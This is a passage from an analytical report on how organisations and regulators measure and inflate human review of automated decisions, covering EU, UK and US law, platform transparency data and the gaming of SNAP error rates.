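X is the extreme case. In the first 100 days it filed about 466,000 records and reported no automation in any of them. Yet its own report for an overlapping period of 54 days listed 56,000 actions against content, 36.5% of them automated, and 2 million against accounts, 74.3% of them automated. According to the database, X also dealt with every item on the day it was created, which would be hard to do without automation. *Trading nuance for scale* cites two other studies from 2023 that noticed the same contradiction.

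Two years later, little had changed. X filed about 220,000 records for the second half of 2025. It marked nearly all of them as involving no automation and almost always dated the decision to the day the content appeared. It also classed almost all of them as "synthetic media", a category for content such as AI-generated images. Half of its records reached the database more than a month after the decision.

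X files database records only for illegal content, not for the posts and accounts it restricts for breaking its own rules, so the table shows no database entries to compare with the 20.87 million actions in its report. Someone who had only the database would conclude that X removes very little and relies on people for almost everything. The audit gave X the lowest possible score for its database records, but its transparency report was more detailed than most and tied for the highest score of the eight.

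The contradiction was found only because the DSA makes platforms describe the same decisions twice. An auditor with one log, like the ones that benefits offices and banks keep, has nothing to compare it with. But two matching records could still both be wrong, since the company writes both. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) therefore propose checking them against the platforms' actual data as well.

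### What reversed decisions reveal

The DSA comes closest to requiring human review when users complain to the platform about a removal. Platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", not solely by automated means. In effect this sets a review target of 100% for complaints, but "supervision" is vague, and a platform might argue that batch approvals like Cigna's are enough.

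The results of complaints provide some evidence about the original decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the Act's first two years. The platforms themselves therefore judged a very large number of restrictions to be mistakes, or at least not worth defending. But these reversals equal only about 1.3% of the statements that the database's live summary showed for a single six-month period.

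The true share of mistakes could be much higher, because a platform can reverse a wrong decision on appeal only if somebody appeals. Most people probably don't bother over a deleted comment, and many of Cigna's patients paid the bill rather than appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 300 of them wrongly. Users appeal 10% of the wrong removals and 1% of the rest, so the platform receives 127 appeals. If it judges them all correctly, it reverses 30 of them, or 24%, although only 3% of its removals were wrong.

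If the platform then makes the appeal form harder to find, and only a third as many people in each group use it, the reversal rate is still 24%, but the platform corrects 10 mistakes instead of 30. If it also rubber-stamps appeals and reverses only half of the decisions it should, the rate falls to 12% and its original decisions look more accurate. A low reversal rate is therefore a good sign only if appealing is easy and the people who handle appeals take them seriously.

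Reversals also reveal little about whether moderators or software made the mistake. The templates divide complaints by the kind of restriction and by the outcome, but not by how automated the first decision was. If they did, regulators could compare how often platforms reverse "fully" and "partially" automated removals of similar posts. If the human step prevented mistakes, platforms should reverse partially automated removals less often, provided that users were equally likely to appeal both kinds.

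Users can also turn to an independent dispute body, whose members' pay must not depend on the outcome. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. These reviews are a better check than a company's review of its own work, but the cases come from a tiny group of unusually persistent users, so the 52% doesn't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole. The rulings don't bind the platforms, but platforms have to report the percentage of rulings against them that they carried out.

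## Changing what counts as a decision

An organisation that chooses what counts as a decision can raise its review rate without reviewing any more cases. Most of the eight platforms had inconsistent records of how many moderation decisions they had made.

Suppose a benefits office's software produces 1,000 outcomes in a month and caseworkers review 200 of them, a review rate of 20%. The office then says that 700 of the outcomes nobody reviewed were only "triage". It now has 300 decisions and 200 reviews, so it reports 67%. An office with N outcomes and R reviews that wants to report a rate of T has to rename this many outcomes:

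N − R/T

To report 90%, this office would have to rename 778 outcomes. To report 100%, it would have to rename all 800 that nobody reviewed.

If 3% of the outcomes are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly, 24 of the 30 wrong outcomes go unreviewed, whatever the office calls them. But the office's count of unreviewed wrong decisions falls from 24 to three, because it now classes the other 21 as triage. The people affected may also lose the right to an explanation or an appeal, which usually depends on there being a decision. For example, someone whose claim sits in a low-priority pile may never get a letter to appeal against.

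If the software puts claims in order and caseworkers later read them all, the sorting is only triage and at most delays some claims. A reasonable test is what happens to the person if nobody does anything more. If the claim lapses or the applicant never hears back, the sorting was in effect a decision.

### Four ways to shrink the denominator

A firm might receive 1,000 applications for a job and use software to score them from 0 to 100. The software vendor can say that it only supplies a score and that the firm decides, while the firm can say that the software only makes a recommendation, because a recruiter clicks "reject".

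The firm can also **split the decision into steps**. For example, the software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants at a "screening" step, and a recruiter reads the other 100 applications. If the firm counts only the last step as a hiring decision, it can report a 100% review rate even though a person read only 10% of the applications.

The firm can also **move human judgement to the design stage**. For example, its managers agree in January that nobody who scores below 60 gets an interview, and the firm counts that meeting as human judgement on everyone the software rejects in March.

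Any of these descriptions may be true. A recruiter at one firm may well treat the score as one opinion among several and often disagree with it. But a firm where the recruiter clicks through the list can describe itself in the same words, and for a long time European law gave both firms a reason to do so.

### The word "solely" in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Read literally, "solely" means that a single human click takes a decision outside the Article. At ten seconds a click, the firm could exempt its decisions on all 1,000 applications in under three hours.

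In 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner called rubber-stamping automated decisions "quasi-automation" and warned that rules written for purely automated decisions do not cover it, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). Courts have since closed part of this gap.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it explained its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

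The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from anyone. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA could decline to explain because it had not refused the loan.

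The ruling makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by calling a decision a score, but it leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on the score for the article to apply. Refusing nearly everyone below a certain score is clearly enough, but it is less clear whether refusing 60% of them after reading their bank statements would be. The bureau's duties also depend on how lenders use its scores, which it may not be able to see.

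Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for suspected fraud, and argued that these decisions were not solely automated because employees had checked the software's findings. A lower court accepted this argument, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that its staff had the knowledge to judge the cases, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before deactivating their accounts.

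The appeal court expected Uber to show what the employee had contributed, not just that an employee had taken part. Uber knew how its staff had handled the cases, while the drivers had seen only a message on their phones.

*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority has since gone further, fining Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and failing to tell them about the automation. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud and permanently closed some when customer ratings stayed low. Uber is appealing. It says that people are now involved in these decisions, and the regulator agrees that the violations have stopped. If a fine of that size survives the appeal, saving money by using a purely nominal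 reviewer will be much riskier than it was in 2018.

### The British test and the "red" candidates

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, this depends on whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect. The person needs the authority, discretion and competence to change it, and someone who simply applies the system's result is not meaningfully involved.

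The same reform reduced what an organisation gains by denying that its decisions are automated. The old Article 22 prohibited most solely automated decisions with significant effects, so a token reviewer could determine whether a system was legal. Now an organisation may usually automate such decisions as long as it informs people, lets them contest the result and offers human intervention. A token reviewer only lets it avoid providing those safeguards. This could lead organisations to label automated decisions more honestly, though privacy advocates may see the law as weaker.

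So far the labels have not been very reliable. When the ICO looked at how employers use software to screen candidates, most employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the low-scoring ones.

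In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each job candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager entered them and could have read the full answers.

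So a single tool can support the decision about one candidate and make the decision about the next. If 150 of 1,000 candidates are green, 250 are amber and 600 are red, the employer may believe that a person reviewed all 1,000, but by the ICO's test the 600 red candidates had no meaningful review. The mistakes that hurt candidates most are probably among those 600, since a manager who reads the answers can still reject a weak candidate marked green.

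The ICO's findings come from voluntary talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator may be more careful than average, so the problem may be worse elsewhere. The report shows that employers misdescribe their decisions, but it does not give the share of rejections that were empty.

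Official statistics rely on employers' own labels for their systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of its new guidance, cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO observes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that true automation is rare because people remain involved. Its own recruitment report casts doubt on this, because if most of those employers were wrong about their tools, other businesses probably misreport theirs too.

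The figures for oversight have the same weakness. In another survey cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output, and 2% reported no oversight. The manager in the case study could truthfully have given the same answer as the 84%.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an American advocacy group, objects that the British rules leave a "massive loophole" because they do not cover a human who acts purely on the machine's conclusion. This seems to misread the test, since the ICO treats that case as solely automated. The objection is more plausible as a prediction of what will happen in practice, because each organisation judges for itself whether its human involvement is meaningful, and a rejected candidate who never learns about the software has no reason to dispute that judgment.

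The ICO also rejects the argument that human choices at the design stage count as involvement in the decision. People choose what a scoring tool looks for and how much weight each quality gets, but they do so long before a particular candidate applies, so they cannot influence that candidate's result. However, the draft guidance, which was open for consultation until 29 May 2026, excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set. Inside Privacy gives the example of accepting or declining payment cards by type.

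That exception makes sense for payment cards, but it could apply much more widely. One could call Cigna's list of acceptable tests a rule set by people, although nobody could have applied it fairly without reading the patient's record.

### New York's hiring law and the missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 narrowly defines an "automated employment decision tool" as one that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use such a tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

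The city's rules then narrowed that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person. An employer that counts the score for 30% of the result and an interview for 40% can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply, even if applicants with low scores rarely get an interview.

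In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The study does not show that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used any such software, and others may have used it in a way that fell outside the definition. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to publish it. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that the law does not cover.

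This may be a worse problem than the low number, because an employer that uses definitions to avoid being covered by the law reports nothing, so the city has to find out which employers to ask.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado's new law on automated decisions uses a wider definition that is harder to avoid. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the law covers technology whose output people use to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision about a person, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. The output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

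It is very hard to prove from outside that a score influenced someone's thinking, so Colorado's draft rules would presume it in some cases. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, a score, ranking or recommendation would be presumed to have influenced a decision if it was about the person concerned, the decision-maker saw it beforehand and the outcome was consistent with it. The draft also covered output that screened the information before it reached the decision-maker. This clause would cover employers that split a decision into steps, because the software that removed 900 applicants has shaped what the recruiter sees.

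The department adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes an example from the adopted text. A hiring manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their AI scores. The law still presumes that the scores had a material influence, because the manager saw them while deciding. The manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence.

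The evidence has to show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output. The reviewer must also have had the authority and expertise to do so, and "the time reasonably necessary". The time requirement is unusual and valuable. If a recruiter had 1,000 applications to review in a 40-hour week, the employer would have to argue that 2.4 minutes was enough for each, and Cigna would have had to argue the same for 1.2 seconds per case.

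Under a literal reading of Article 22, a person's glance at the score takes a decision outside the law's scope, whereas in Colorado it brings the decision within scope, and only a documented review takes it out again. The European Data Protection Supervisor has also proposed a presumption for systems that staff rely on heavily.

If the law covers a decision, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation of the software's role within 30 days. Applicants can also ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and in which AI "may not assist". According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules specify when companies can decline such a request and also cover decisions about existing loans.

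Employers will no doubt find ways to produce the evidence with little effort. They could add a box to tick ("I have read the CV"), or keep each file open for three minutes. Staney's list of evidence includes decisions that went against the software, which gives employers a reason to keep a few overrides on file whether or not the software was wrong. But an investigator can compare a claimed review with the CV and the interview notes, which give them more to check than the word "support" does.

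None of this has been tried in practice. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Staney adds that a court order, issued in a challenge by the AI company xAI, has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The presumption also determines only whether the law applies, so an employer covered by the law may still have treated everyone fairly.

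### When the output really is advice

Business groups opposed the presumption, with some good arguments. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that it "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption also applies to a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons.

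Agreement alone is very weak evidence that the software influenced the reviewer. Suppose each gives the right yes-or-no answer 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree in about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), even if the reviewer never looks at the software's answer. A low override rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping for the same reason.

Still, the presumption can be rebutted, and the employer is better placed than a rejected applicant to bear the burden of proof. The employer knows what the reviewer read and can keep a record of it at little cost, while the applicant can find out almost nothing. Crenshaw's stronger point is that if careful and careless review both bring a tool under the law, employers have less reason to pay for careful review. The quality of the rebuttal therefore matters, because employers have a reason to review properly if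 doing so reliably exempts them from the law.

The department had asked for views on two standards. Under the stricter one, a score counted unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the looser one, it could be disregarded if other information played a significantly larger role. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the looser standard would make it easier to argue that a tool fell outside the law. Crenshaw reports that the department chose that standard for its October draft.

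Lenders, represented by the American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), wanted more. The association pointed out that in high-volume lending a fixed policy, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a credit score below a minimum, often determines the outcome. It asked the department to accept such policies as evidence that the software's output had not materially influenced the decision.

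It seems reasonable to accept the bankruptcy rule as human judgement, because a bankruptcy is a fact that the applicant can check and dispute, and the lender has decided openly what follows from it. But a credit score is itself the output of software, so a lender that refuses everyone below 620 is relying on that software as heavily as possible, roughly as in the SCHUFA case. Accepting the minimum score as human judgement would reward lenders for moving people from reviewing applications to designing the rule.

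Another argument is about cost. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that Colorado's threshold was far lower than the one in California's privacy regulations, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside those regulations if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions describe a real review reasonably well, and a company that meets them arguably should be exempt.

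A very wide definition would cover spreadsheets that add up test marks and programs that sort applications alphabetically. Companies would have to write notices about them, candidates would stop reading the notices, and reviewers would spend time on outcomes that hardly matter. In the invented agency with 500 review hours, checking too many low-risk cases reduced the number of errors caught.

A wide definition of a decision can even make the review rate easier to inflate. Suppose the benefits office with 1,000 outcomes and 200 reviews starts counting 4,000 automatic corrections to the format of addresses, each of which a clerk confirms with a click. Its review rate rises from 20% to 84%, because it now has 5,000 decisions and 4,200 reviews. An office can also raise its rate by leaving out serious decisions that nobody reviewed. A regulator that wants a usable rate has to set the list of decisions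 in advance and report the serious ones separately.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* deals with some of this through exclusions. It exempts narrow procedural tasks, spam filters and anti-money-laundering controls, so it wouldn't cover alerts like those at US Bank. It also exempts tools that summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, as long as they don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

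Organisations may now favour the label "summary", because summaries are exempt. A language model that condenses a ten-page application into four sentences has to leave things out, and a recruiter who reads only the summary may never learn about the applicant's best project. The department's August draft addressed part of this problem by defining an inference to include any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". That definition would cover a summary that calls someone a weak communicator, but probably not one that omits the project.

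Even with the exclusions, the law is broad. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded that the draft presumption would apply to most software for ranking CVs, screening applicants and scoring structured interviews. That breadth looks justified for hiring, since the ICO found that these tools were making decisions even though they were described as decision support.

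### California's word "primarily"

California has taken a middle course on automated firing and discipline. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, complaining that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". On 30 September 2026 he signed a successor, SB 947, which applies from July 2027. According to SmarterArticles, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate its output before they act on it, and they may not use output that the person can't corroborate.

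California's existing definition of an automated decision system already excludes spam filters, calculators and databases, according to a legislative analysis of the bill. Lawmakers nevertheless narrowed the bill as it advanced. In an earlier version described by the Legislature, the duty applied whenever an employer used a system's output "to assist" in the decision. According to a later legislative analysis, it applies when the employer "primarily relies" on the output. The California Senate still used the word "assist" when it announced that the bill had passed.

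The change lets an employer avoid the duty by deciding that the software was only its second most important reason. New York's rules use a similar test, based on which factor has the most weight, and they also leave that judgment to employers.

The review itself may also have become easier. Both analyses describe an "independent investigation" by the human reviewer. CDF Labor Law (2026), summarising the bill as passed, writes that the reviewer may corroborate the decision with "the data used to produce the ADS output" or with other supporting information, such as personnel files and witness interviews.

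Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 50 minutes. A reviewer who checks the scanner data will find the same 50 minutes. To learn that the scanner was broken, or that she was helping an injured colleague, the reviewer has to ask somebody. Checking the original data catches arithmetic mistakes and mixed-up names, but it can't reveal facts that were never recorded.

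An investigation of that kind would be practical. SmarterArticles cites Amazon's figures for a warehouse in Baltimore, which show that it dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. A lawyer for the company had written that its system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. Spending two hours investigating each dismissal would have taken about 600 hours, roughly a third of one person's working year. Investigating warnings would take longer in total because they are more common, but lack of time is a much weaker excuse here than it was for the Polish caseworkers.

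An employer notifies a dismissed worker about the software only if it concludes that it relied primarily on the software. Workers cannot sue under the law, and penalties run to $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will therefore have to look for violations among employers that sent no notice, most of which may have had no reason to send one.

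## What happens when reviewers are scored on their findings

A regulator who doesn't trust review counts could instead measure how many mistakes reviewers find. The US government does this with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps. Reviewers re-examine a sample of cases, and a state can receive a bonus or a penalty based on the share of money it paid wrongly. The reviewers work for the states whose decisions they check, and those decisions are about eligibility and benefit amounts, not the output of AI.

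### How a state measures its own mistakes

States decide who gets SNAP benefits and how much, and until now the federal government has paid for them. Every year, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. Its quality control staff check each household's size, income and deductions and work out the correct benefit. Overpayments and underpayments are added together, so if one household gets $60 too much and another gets $50 too little, the error is $110.

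According to *SNAP Quality Control*, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), states review about 50,000 cases a year, and USDA, which runs the program, rechecks about half of them. USDA combines the two sets of results to calculate each state's error rate. By comparison, Fannie Mae's second check covers about one loan in a hundred.

USDA paid bonuses to the states with the lowest and the most improved error rates, and it could fine states whose rates stayed high. The USDA Office of Inspector General reported in 2015 that states had received more than $220 million in bonuses since 2004 and almost $27 million in penalties. It warned that states had a conflict of interest, because they could lose money by reporting their errors accurately and gain money by explaining them away.

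The federal government could also lower the rate by changing what counted as an error. In 2012 USDA raised the threshold from $25 to $50, so a $40 mistake no longer counted. The next year it reported a national error rate of 3.2%, the lowest in the program's history.

### Rechecking only the errors

In 2008 Wisconsin began using Julie Osnes Consulting to go over the errors its reviewers had found. The state's error rate fell from 7.38% in fiscal 2008 to 1.1% in 2009, according to Agri-Pulse (2017), a farm-policy news outlet. Wisconsin earned a $2.86 million bonus for 2009. Osnes and the company that had subcontracted the work to it received 15% of that, about $429,000, so their pay depended on the reviewers reporting fewer errors.

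Wisconsin later admitted to six improper practices, listed in the Justice Department's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*. Staff gave cases with errors extra scrutiny in the hope of overturning the error or dropping the case. They asked beneficiaries leading questions, applied policies selectively, and discouraged people from cooperating so that staff could drop those people's cases. They also disputed every difference with USDA and left verifying information out of the documents that federal reviewers saw.

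Extra scrutiny can do harm, even though a reviewer who finds an error ought to make sure it is real. Suppose a state reviews 1,000 cases and its staff flag 70 as wrong. They are mistaken about 20 of these and have missed 20 real errors among the other 930, so the true number of errors is also 70. The table counts cases instead of dollars to keep the arithmetic simple, and each of the last two rows adds to the one above it.

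| What the state does next | Cases in the sample | Errors reported | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the first results | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |
| Rechecks all 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |
| Rechecks only the 70 flagged cases | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Also drops 30 cases with real errors | 970 | 20 | 2.1% |
| Also finds excuses for 10 more errors | 970 | 10 | 1.0% |

When staff recheck only the flagged cases, they remove false alarms but never look for the errors they missed. An auditor who examined the 20 corrections one by one would find them all correct, but the error rate would still be too low. For this reason, USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*, a 2016 internal memo, gives extra scrutiny of error cases as an example of bias.

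Dropping cases can also look legitimate, because some have to leave the sample when households refuse to provide the information reviewers need. A household that has received too much may have to pay back the excess, so if a reviewer hints that cooperation is optional, the household will probably refuse.

The consultant gave blunter instructions in Virginia, training the state's staff to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct, as the state admitted in the Justice Department's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*. If they couldn't, they were to find a reason to drop the case. The staff told their supervisors that these methods lacked integrity and broke USDA's rules. The employees said the quality control manager responded by threatening to fire them, giving them bad performance reviews and taking away their right to work from home.

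The households could lose money too. States have to pay the difference to people who received too little, so when a reviewer records an underpayment as correct, the family may never get that money.

### Why the second check failed

USDA's reviewers relied heavily on the files that the states gave them. If a state removes a payslip showing that a household earned too much to qualify, a careful federal reviewer may well agree that the payment was correct. Their agreement then looks like strong evidence, although both reviews relied on the same incomplete file. The matching records that a platform submits to the European Commission have the same weakness.

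USDA also had reasons to want a low error rate. It used the rate to report its own improper payments, and the agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, boasted in 2015 that it was one of the lowest in the federal government. In the ten years before the Inspector General's audit, USDA had fully reviewed the quality control process in only three of the eight states the auditors visited. It also helped pay for the consultants, because it reimbursed half of what states spent on quality control, according to the Justice Department's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*.

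The practices would not have shown up in a log of completed reviews, but state employees helped to expose them by raising concerns with investigators. Some agency staff had written down the consultants' instructions because they thought USDA "would ultimately catch on".

The Inspector General's auditors found that all eight states had used consultants or special committees to reduce the errors they reported. USDA objected that the auditors had looked at few cases and ignored other possible reasons for the falling error rates. The auditors replied that they had chosen the cases at random and that the rates had generally dropped only after a consultant arrived. The methods that Virginia and Wisconsin admitted to are much stronger evidence than this timing, which is weak on its own because a good consultant might have helped caseworkers make fewer mistakes.

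USDA's own inspections soon supported the auditors. By May 2016 its teams had visited 21 states and found only Idaho free of bias. Seventeen of the states had reduced errors before reporting them, and Alaska had destroyed records. Agri-Pulse reports that USDA eventually found biased practices in 42 of the 53 state and territorial agencies.

The lowest reported error rates were the least reliable. Eight states reported rates of 1.16% or lower for 2014. Seven of them had been clients of Osnes, and USDA found problems in all eight. Because of the bias in the reviews, USDA published no national rate for 2015 and lacked the figure it needed to manage the program.

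### What the states repaid

The Justice Department sued nobody to judgment over these practices, but it reached settlements with eight states and the consultant.

| Who paid | Amount | Bonus years in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | $17,500,000 | 2011–2012 |
| Texas | $15,294,360 | 2010, 2013–2014 |
| Virginia | $7,150,436 | 2011–2013 |
| Wisconsin | $6,991,905 | 2009–2011 |
| Tennessee | $6,854,416 | 2013–2014 |
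| Mississippi | about $5 million | 2012–2013 |
| Louisiana | $3,984,254 | 2012–2013 |
| Alaska | $2,489,999 | 2010–2013 |
| Osnes and her company | $751,571 | – |

The Justice Department's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million* announced the last of these settlements and put the total at over $67 million. The amounts in the table add up to about $66 million, including Mississippi's, which comes from the Associated Press' *Mississippi to Pay $5M to Settle Food Stamp Data Claims*. Florida also gave up $14.7 million in unpaid bonuses, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*.

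The evidence is strongest for Virginia and Wisconsin, which admitted what they had done. The claims against Texas, Louisiana, Florida and Tennessee are allegations without any finding of liability, as the announcements state for Texas (Justice Department's *Texas Health and Human Services Commission Agrees to Pay Over $15 Million*) and Louisiana (Justice Department's *Louisiana Department of Children and Family Services Agrees to Pay*). The Justice Department also described its claims against Alaska as allegations.

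### Scores inside a company

A company that checks its own work can bias the results in the same way, as Citi allegedly did with its mortgages. Suppose a lender sets a 5% target for defective loans and lets the people who made the loans dispute the findings. They will dispute the loans marked defective but not the ones marked clean. Even if they win only valid disputes, the measured defect rate will be too low, as it was for the state that rechecked only its 70 flagged cases.

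Scoring individual reviewers can also encourage them to guess what an auditor would decide instead of using their own judgment. Suppose a platform has an auditor recheck a sample of the posts a moderator has reviewed, and scores the moderator by how often the two agree. If she is fairly sure that a post is satire and should stay up, but expects the auditor to miss the joke, removing it is better for her score. Copying the auditor may improve her decisions if the auditor is usually right. But the score also gives her a reason to ignore her knowledge of a language or community on the posts where it would help most.

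Small samples also encourage disputes. If the platform audits 50 posts a week and requires 95% agreement, a moderator passes with two disagreements and fails with three. A moderator who agrees with the auditor on 96% of posts on average will still fail in about a third of weeks by chance alone. Because contesting one borderline post could turn a failing week into a passing one, she has a good reason to argue about it. She has no reason to mention a mistake that the auditor overlooked.

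### When the error rate determines what a state pays

The stakes for SNAP reviewers have since risen sharply. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, makes states with high error rates pay part of the benefits themselves. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control* (2026), a state pays 5% of its benefits if its error rate is at least 6%, 10% if the rate is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10%. The payments are due to begin in October 2027, and for the first year a state may choose to use its error rate from either fiscal 2025 or 2026.

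USDA (2026) put the national error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments. *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that nine states had rates low enough to owe nothing, while several dozen might have to pay. The national rate is nearly three times the 3.66% reported for 2014, but the 2014 figure was unreliable, so nobody can say how much of the increase reflects worse decisions and how much reflects more honest reviews.

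Suppose a state pays out $2 billion in benefits a year. It owes $200 million if its error rate is 9.9% and $300 million if the rate is 10.0%. The difference is about 35 times the bonus that Wisconsin earned for 2009. If the state's reviewers check 1,000 households with an average benefit of $300, the sample covers $300,000 in benefits. Finding that one household should have received nothing adds $300 in errors, which raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. Leaving aside the federal adjustment, that finding could move the state from 9.9% to 10.0% and cost it $100 million.

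Chance also has a large effect on what a state owes. Brookings' *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* objects that the samples are small and the uncertainty is large compared with the width of the tiers. In the invented state, suppose 18% of households get the wrong amount, and each error is half the household's benefit. The true error rate is then 9%, but a sample of 1,000 would usually give a figure between about 7.8% and 10.2%. Depending on the sample, the state could owe $100 million, $200 million or $300 million for the same quality of decisions.

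The payments may not start on time. Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, reports that leaders of the agriculture committees in both houses of Congress unveiled a farm bill on 6 December 2026 that would postpone the payments until fiscal 2030. Congress has not yet passed the bill.

### A reward for making more mistakes

The 2025 law also gives some states a reason to keep their error rate high. Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Gaming SNAP Error Rates to Avoid Federal Penalties*, explain that a state with a rate above 13.34% in fiscal 2025 can delay its payments until 2029, or until 2030 if its rate is above that level in 2026. Senators added this exception for states with exceptionally high rates. Hawaii cut its rate from 20.94% in 2023 to 6.68% in 2024. If its rate stayed there, it would have to pay more than $30 million that it could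 have postponed with a rate above 13.34%.

New Mexico's rate was 14.61% in 2024. The head of its benefits division described a "balancing act" of lowering the rate, but not before fiscal 2026 ended. Falling below the threshold before then could have cost the state up to $153 million.

FOX 45's *‘Wrong and corrupt’* reports a more serious allegation from former employees in Maryland, who said two senior officials planned to "leave correctable errors uncorrected", especially in complicated cases where the errors would be easier to hide. One former employee believes the department fired them for reporting the plan. The department did not deny the allegations in its official statements, but it said it was still working to reduce errors, and the governor's office said the same. State Republicans called for an investigation, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Maryland GOP Calls for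 Probe of SNAP Error Allegations* (2026).

Maryland's error rate fell from 13.64% in 2024 to 13.08% in 2025, according to the television station WMAR. The 2025 rate is below the threshold, but it doesn't refute the allegations, because the alleged plan began in late summer 2025 and was meant to affect the 2026 rate.

If the allegations are true, Maryland's reviewers could report every error accurately, and those findings would qualify the state for the delay. The reviews in Virginia and Wisconsin had become unreliable, but the alleged plan in Maryland would have made the decisions themselves worse, which is the more harmful effect that Campbell described.

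### New pressure on caseworkers and reviewers

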